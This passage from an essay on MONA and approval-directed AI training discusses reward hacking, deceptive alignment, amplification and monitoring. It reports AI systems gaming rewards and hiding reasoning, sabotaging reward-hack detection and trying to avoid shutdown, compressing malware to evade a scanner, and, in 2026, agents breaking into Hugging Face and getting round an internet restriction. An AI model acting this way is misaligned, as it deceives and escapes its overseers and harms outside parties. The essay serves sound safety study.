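| She finishes the task, in reality or in an accurate simulator, and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
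| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | It rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first option corresponds to the overseer who expects the clerk to take over. The main experiments with language models used the second.

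The researchers also tested something close to the fourth option in the loan task. After the agent's first step, a model that didn't change during training completed the task, and the result served as the approval for that first step. This prevented the agent from coordinating with its later self. But the agent quickly learned to influence the other model, and nationality affected the decisions again. The agent was still short-sighted, because its training counted only the approval for the present step, but that approval depended on the final result.

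This can happen even if the overseer doesn't observe results, because she may predict them. Filan described an agent that proposes an unusual company structure. The overseer approves because she can see that it will make money, but not that the money will come from something shady. She would refuse if she foresaw both, and would have no special reason to approve if she foresaw neither.

Lindner thought this combination was unlikely when a person imagines the consequences of a plan, because she would normally predict the profit by thinking about where it comes from. He agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet on a high score. Filan's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is an agent that hands the work to another program, company or person that is good at reaching a target. The overseer may not know how the target will be reached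 but can still correctly predict that it will be. Lindner accepted that approving of this delegation brings the outcome reward back into the rating, and he had no general way of preventing it.

Overseers may still need to see some of the actual results of an agent's actions. In the discussion of the researchers' blog post, a reader worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that look good but accomplish nothing. Shah imagined an agent that clicks on the menu by mistake while booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer who approves the click. On the next step, she would see the menu and approve of going back. He recommended letting her see the immediate result of each click before she rates it, which should prevent many such mistakes. By the theorem's logic, this gives the agent an incentive to influence what appears on the next screen, but not anything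 after that.

### Whether short-sighted training makes short-sighted agents

The theorem describes what training rewards, but not what a trained network computes when it chooses an action. A network might have goals for the distant future and still take the highest-rated action at every step, for example because it predicts that training would otherwise change it. This is the deceptive alignment that Cohen and Hutter considered in their defence of copying.

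Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and credit Ngo's objections for much of their discussion of it. An agent might reason about its own goals and pick a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA's training wouldn't encourage this, but the kind of agent that does well in other respects might also reason this way. They also point out that each step toward a disastrous multi-step hack might happen to look best to people. They can't rule out either possibility.

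A small decision problem in the MONA paper shows why a general guarantee is hard to prove. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper of two paths and, by luck, gets the best available return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and gets −91. Similarly, an agent could prepare for a hack by accident, because the preparations looked good for some other reason, and then need only a short plan to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues think hacks found by accident are much less dangerous than training that searches for them.

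Ngo, Shah and Hubinger discussed how training relates to reasoning in 2020. Ngo expected that if anyone could define short-sighted reasoning, far-sighted training could produce it at least as well as short-sighted training. Shah said that he, Ngo and Demski saw benefits in short-sighted reasoning but doubted that short-sighted training was likely to produce it.

Hubinger cared less about short-sighted training than about short-sighted reasoning, which he saw as a way to avoid deceptive alignment. He tentatively defined an agent as reasoning short-sightedly if its goal concerns only its output, not the output's effects. For example, a model might try to give the answer HCH would give. HCH thinks about the long term, so its answers could still serve long-term goals, but the model's own goal would be only to match them.

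Another participant asked what would make training select this model over one that pursues the same goals as HCH. The two might give identical answers on the training questions, but Hubinger argued that they differ internally. A model that copies an agent with an odd habit will copy the habit too, whereas a model that pursues the agent's reward directly won't. He accepted that far-sighted training might produce a short-sighted agent. But he argued that imitative amplification needs short-sighted training, because otherwise it turns into approval-based amplification and loses its guarantees of approaching HCH. He thought the model's own reasoning mattered too, since a model that tries to minimize its errors over many rounds, instead of just imitating HCH, will give simpler answers to make its task easier.

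Demski thought calling a short-sighted copy of a far-sighted planner "myopic" was misleading, since the copy does whatever the planner would do. He wanted a definition based on Shah's argument that small errors in approval are unlikely to lead to disaster. By that standard, training a model to imitate HCH would be acceptable if the errors in different answers were unrelated, but not if one wrong conclusion about human values affected many answers.

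In the interview with Filan, Lindner agrees with Ngo that a policy that manipulates its overseer over many steps could score best even under MONA. But he thinks training is much less likely to find such a policy, because each change to the agent has to increase approval of a present action. In his view, Ngo's example starts with an agent that is already planning against its overseer.

Filan wasn't sure that small steps help. He imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that is mildly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer predicts that she will enjoy it and rate it highly, so she rates it highly now. Each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval, and training moves towards a chemical that overwhelms her judgement. Lindner conceded that he couldn't say why this wouldn't happen. He said it depends on how often an action that looks good now also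 helps set up a hack. He thought an overseer who saw the whole future simulated, including herself taking the chemical, would be more suspicious than one who rated it after taking it.

The experiment with a network that always blocked the camera bears on only part of this disagreement. MONA removed the hack because the agent kept performing it during training. If an agent followed the overseer's ratings in training and planned to hack later, MONA would have nothing to correct. Lindner says that MONA mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not goals that a model picks up in some other way.

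### When an outer loop restores the long view

Short-sighted training is usually part of a larger process in which developers train several versions of a model, compare them and keep the best. If they compare long-term results, this selection can favour models for long-term effects that played no part in the training itself.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) with a simple test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own later self. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward and raises its reward on the next step. A fully short-sighted agent should always defect, because it is trained only on its present reward.

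Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. An agent that always cooperates soon averages 0.5 a step, and one that always defects averages 0. But at every step, defecting gives 0.5 more immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents that happen to cooperate collect more reward over time, so the outer loop copies them. In some experiments, agents then learned to cooperate, even though the training inside the loop was short-sighted.

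Some agents that used Q-learning also failed the test. The researchers fixed this by moving agents between copies of the environment during training. An agent then no longer faces the situation it created, so its cooperation benefits whichever agent comes next.

The same could happen with MONA. In the coding task, trivial tests gave the highest measured score. A company that trained ten agents with MONA and released the one with the highest measured total would choose the agent most likely to write trivial tests. A developer can avoid this by comparing the agents using the same approval that trained them, or with reliable tests kept out of training. The theorem on control incentives doesn't cover selection between agents, because its diagram includes only the scores that train a single agent.

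### Whether single-step hacks stay small

MONA relies partly on the judgement that single-step hacks are less dangerous than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one action can do only limited harm if developers keep steps small, and that a single-step hack is more likely to make an agent useless than harmful. Lindner told Filan that he was much more worried about multi-step hacks in future systems, which he expected to be more severe and much harder to fix.

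This assumes that an agent that learns a small hack doesn't learn anything worse along with it. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper, gives some reason to doubt that. Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating in short tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring rule. The models then cheated in new settings and tended to choose graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also behaved badly in ways unrelated to scoring, such as trying to avoid shutdown.

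The models in that study learned by copying examples of cheating rather than by discovering hacks through reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. Some of the hacks needed very little planning, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

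As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to fake good behaviour and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The researchers suspected that the model had learned to see itself as the kind of system that cheats. They tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. The model still learned the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that whether hacks lead to wider misbehaviour depends on what cheating means in context, and that a hack's small size isn't enough to prevent it.

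Neither study used MONA, but their results matter for it because MONA relies on other methods to prevent single-step hacks. A MONA agent that learned to return expected answers for known tests might generalize in the same way. It could then acquire a general tendency to deceive or sabotage, even though no reward for later steps had reinforced it. In that case, preventing multi-step hacks would partly depend on preventing single-step ones.

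## What an approval-directed agent gives up in performance

An overseer who approves only actions whose value she can see will sometimes reject very good ones. In the ordering example, the assistant finished 10 units when its ratings assumed the clerk's habits, while an assistant that optimized all ten days finished 27. The 17-unit difference is a loss if the company would have been happy to grant the permissions, but worth accepting if it wouldn't have.

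According to Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital, the agent's decisions can be no better than its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is lower, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. The agent may do worse than this. Suppose a job offers 100 good plans, of which the agent can find 80 and the overseer can recognize 60. At best, the agent finds all 60 that the overseer recognizes. At worst, the overseer's 60 include the 20 that the agent misses, leaving 40 plans that pass both. If their blind spots are unrelated, about 48 are left.

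An approval-directed agent's performance depends on how well the overseer judges plans, and people often judge plans better than they invent them. Lindner told Filan (2025) that he quite often reads a student's research proposal and finds a great idea he would never have had himself. He therefore expects that his feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does, and that better researchers could take it further. He doesn't claim that such an agent would match what outcome optimization might achieve with luck or a well-specified reward, but he thinks it could still be good enough to automate alignment research, for example.

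### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a blunder, and only later saw it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer could not have predicted how much it would help.

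The rules of Go settle exactly who has won, so AlphaGo's designers could reward the wins they wanted. Training could then safely reinforce moves that nobody understood, because any move that led to more wins was a good one. Most jobs have no rule that settles success so exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strange strategy that scores well may be a discovery, or it may exploit a gap in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people may not be able to tell which, or even notice that they need to ask.

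How much an overseer loses by refusing high-scoring strategies that nobody understands depends on what share of them are real discoveries. Suppose each discovery gains 10 units and each hidden hack loses 100. Accepting all of these strategies is then better than refusing them all only if more than about 91% are discoveries. In Go, all of them are discoveries, so refusing them only loses value.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea once they saw it. A top player might therefore have given it a fairly good rating, though probably not the highest. Filan thinks some of the openings that Go programs have discovered are better examples. In these, a move looks bad until the program has given three unexpected answers to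 the obvious replies. He estimates that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, is often enough to see the point.

He suggested an experiment to measure how much performance is lost. Researchers would train a Go program using the approval of a weaker program, about as strong as a good amateur, and see how far the trained program surpassed its overseer. Go suits this test because the winner is never in doubt, so a better score can't come from a flaw in the reward. Lindner called it a great proposal and thought a program trained this way might become significantly superhuman, though it would miss some exceptional moves.

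In the experiments, MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents mostly because they didn't exploit flaws in the reward. In the loan task, an applicant's cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality, which the agent was supposed to ignore, indicates it every time. The ordinary agent scored close to 100% and the MONA agent close to 70%, so the whole difference came from using nationality. But the researchers chose these tasks because the reward was flawed, so the results don't show how much performance MONA would lose on a task with a good reward.

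### Helping the overseer to judge

Giving the overseer more time is the simplest way to raise the limit. Producing a rating for training can take far longer than the agent will have to act, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the rating could come from a forecasting tournament or an entire research project.

Such ratings take a lot of resources. If rating an action takes ten times the resources of choosing one, rating every action makes training about 11 times as resource-intensive, while rating one action in a hundred adds only 10%. Christiano considered a resource-intensive overseer acceptable if she gives few enough ratings. The agent must then be able to learn what it needs from those few ratings, and one reader of his work worried that a handful wouldn't contain enough information. MONA saves some computation because training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, but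 Lindner expects good approval to take more resources than this saves. He did see a gain in some experiments, where agents found good first steps more easily and then explored from there.

Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano about several of these points, noticed that pursuing approval can also reduce the number of actions an agent is able to compare. Checking an action against a simple reward takes little computation, but an agent that pursues the approval of a sophisticated overseer has to predict her opinion of each action. If a prediction takes ten times as much computation, an agent that could have compared 1,000 actions can compare only 100.

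More time also doesn't give the overseer the knowledge that the agent picked up in training. Wei Dai suggested letting her study the same training data. Christiano agreed that this gives some hope, but saw no guarantee that she could learn as much from the data as the agent had.

Another remedy is to rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores. Christiano writes in the Arbital essay that an agent made of many approval-directed parts may reach decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he calls this "a feature, not a bug". This is how the agent can become better than its overseer. But Hugh then has to trust that good small decisions add up to a good large one, which he can no longer judge himself. Smaller steps also don't help with the Go openings, where a move is good only because of later moves that the overseer hasn't thought of.

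The agent could instead explain to her why its action is good. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent can then earn approval with a persuasive explanation as well as with a good action. The overseer may also need evidence against the action, as with the cat pictures. A second agent could supply this evidence in a debate, but Christiano regarded whether debate works as an open question. He added that an agent may know only from complicated patterns in its training data that an action is good, and no short explanation can convey those patterns.

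### Amplification, and why the overseer can't just say no

Amplification is meant to raise the limit repeatedly by making the overseer more capable as the agent improves. In Christiano's essay, Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, advise him while he rates actions, or directly oversee a more powerful successor.

Christiano expects training on a person's forecasts alone to produce only human-level reasoning about the distant future. He proposes treating good reasoning as a series of short tasks, which people can judge, and then letting the trained system reason for longer than any person could.

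Wei Dai suggested that the overseer reject whatever she doesn't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer for a while, and the suggestion relies on amplification to improve them both later.

Christiano answered that amplification might not make up the loss. If an action X works for reasons that are very hard to discover, the overseer has to reject it until amplification has made her capable enough to understand it. By then the agent is more capable too, and there will be a more sophisticated action Y that works for reasons she still can't follow. She may always lag behind in this way, while a competitor who accepts whatever has worked before can use both X and Y.

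The overseer could accept X because of its record, but misleading results may have shaped that record, as with the defence that disabled its own alarm. To keep both the performance and the protection, she has to know whatever the agent knows about its action, which is the problem of informed oversight.

Amplification may also stall. Suppose, very crudely, that a single number measures ability, that an overseer with helpers is 1.5 times as capable as the current agent, and that the next agent retains 80% of the overseer's ability when it learns from her. Each round then multiplies ability by 1.2, and ten rounds multiply it by about 6. If the next agent retains only 60%, each round multiplies ability by 0.9, so each new agent is less capable than the last.

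In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes writes that he has never believed any of Christiano's amplification algorithms would work very well. He is concerned with radically superintelligent AI, which he expects someone to invent eventually. He thinks agents built by amplification would be too weak to play a major part in causing or solving the danger from such AI, and would matter about as much as search engines do. One reason he gives is that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning, as a person does when she studies a new field.

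Byrnes also refers readers to earlier arguments by Yudkowsky. A commenter objected that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open mathematical problem, and suspected that Yudkowsky's case against reaching superintelligence by amplification either proves too much or shows only that the result can't be expected to be aligned. The model's success would support amplification only if the model had reached that level without training on final results, and the commenter gave no reason to think it had. Despite his doubt, Byrnes still thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may be worth saving, and he hopes to find another way to build one.

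### How long a step should be

Developers can also recover some performance by letting the agent do more before each rating. Lindner gives the example of an agent working on a research task. Instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result, developers could let it work for an hour and rate whether it has a good approach. The table shows what the choice involves for a job of eight hours:

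| Length of a step | Ratings per job | What the overseer has to judge | Longest plan that training can reward for its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 480 | whether a small change helps the job | one minute |
| One hour | 8 | whether the approach is promising | one hour |
| Eight hours | 1 | the finished work | the whole job |

With short steps, nearly all the foresight has to come from the overseer. With longer steps, the agent can work out for itself how to reach a result she recognizes as good, but it can also find ways to cheat within the step. In the last row there is only one step, and rating it by the finished work is outcome optimization.

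Farquhar and colleagues want to limit the length of a step in two ways. The overseer must be able to evaluate the step accurately, and it must be too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. Assistants may help an overseer evaluate longer steps, but the safety limit tightens as the agent improves, because a more capable agent can do more damage in a given time. Farquhar and colleagues expect this limit to be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman agent, and nobody would know exactly what it is.

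Very short steps are wasteful too. Rohin Shah said that if each action of an agent operating a computer were as small as clicking a button, he would group perhaps a hundred of them into one step.

Developers can keep the steps short and have training count only the rewards from the next few steps. Unlike discounting, this gives no weight to rewards beyond that horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so training could still reinforce a large enough hack at that distance, whereas with a fixed horizon of ten steps that reward wouldn't count.

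Other cautious designs have similar settings. Filan guessed that quantilizing, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions, would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. He expected MONA to outperform methods that avoid anything unfamiliar or defer to a person when they expect a low reward. Lindner saw no clear winner between MONA and quantilizing, since developers can make either one bolder or more careful. He wanted to see them compared in practice.

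### What developers reward now

Chatbot training has long been close to approval-direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically score one complete response at a time, which Lindner described in June 2025 as "kind of MONA already". The score reflects what a rater thinks of the response and doesn't depend on what happens later in the conversation.

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI. The company trained an early version, R1-Zero, using simple rules that rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and nobody rated the model's reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. By MONA's definition, a step lasts until the next reward or response from the environment, so thousands of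 words of reasoning and the final answer count as a single step. The training is short-sighted in that sense, but it rewards a result rather than an overseer's opinion. As in Go, this is fairly safe to the extent that the rules identify right answers exactly.

Lindner thought such training might still produce something like a multi-step hack, in which a model writes odd things in its reasoning because they help it score well at the end. He warned that if developers rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model might keep doing this in a hidden form.

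Agents that work through long tasks are further from approval direction. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) that it trained a web-research agent on whether its final answer matched a known correct one. The agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. Because this training optimized for outcomes over many steps, it could reinforce any search that led to a correct answer, even if a person would not have seen the point of that search.

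Researchers have compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final result, mostly in mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two led to similar rates of wrong answers on school problems. Getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated that feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used reward models to choose among many solutions to harder problems. A model trained on ratings of individual steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, versus 72.4% for one trained on final answers.

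DeepSeek had less success when it tried step-level reward models in training, and gave three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, so it has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, which fits the OpenAI result, but thought the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

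All three problems would also affect MONA. Its overseer needs sensible steps and has to judge them, and an agent can still exploit her mistakes one step at a time. But these comparisons don't test MONA's main idea because, as Lindner points out, developers who reward the steps of a model's reasoning usually still train it to maximize the sum of those rewards. A test of MONA would keep the step ratings but stop later ratings from reinforcing earlier steps.

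### When the cost is worth paying

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of using them too low, to justify giving up good strategies that people can't understand. In their view, developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

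Monitoring can backfire if developers train the agent by penalizing it for triggering the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by operating a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A basic scanner catches the malicious code, but if ordinary training penalizes the agent for each alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't reinforce the compression, because an overseer has no reason to think compressed code serves the task better. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

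They therefore made an exception to their advice, saying that a developer may already need MONA if it can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. They also warned that any system whose training includes a monitor's penalty may learn to hide its reasoning if later rewards reinforce earlier steps, as happened in the loan task.

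Neither their paper nor Lindner's interview reports that DeepMind uses MONA for any released model. When a reader asked why companies hadn't adopted it if it worked, Shah declined to speculate but said no AI company was close to having found every useful improvement. He added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably didn't want MONA yet. One of the researchers wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would test the method in more realistic settings. Lindner thought MONA could plausibly even improve performance in the near term if rewards are flawed enough.

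The judgement that the risks were still limited is harder to defend after the events of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had got round a restriction on internet access during a training run, and it paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

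An attack during an evaluation doesn't show that training on final results caused it, or that MONA would have prevented it. An agent can become interested in its score for other reasons, and MONA removes only the reward for acting on that interest over several steps. But the 2025 advice assumed that agents were weak, that little was at stake and that developers would notice misbehaviour in time. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to them. For agents that work with tools over many steps, the exception Farquhar and colleagues made now covers much more than when they wrote it.
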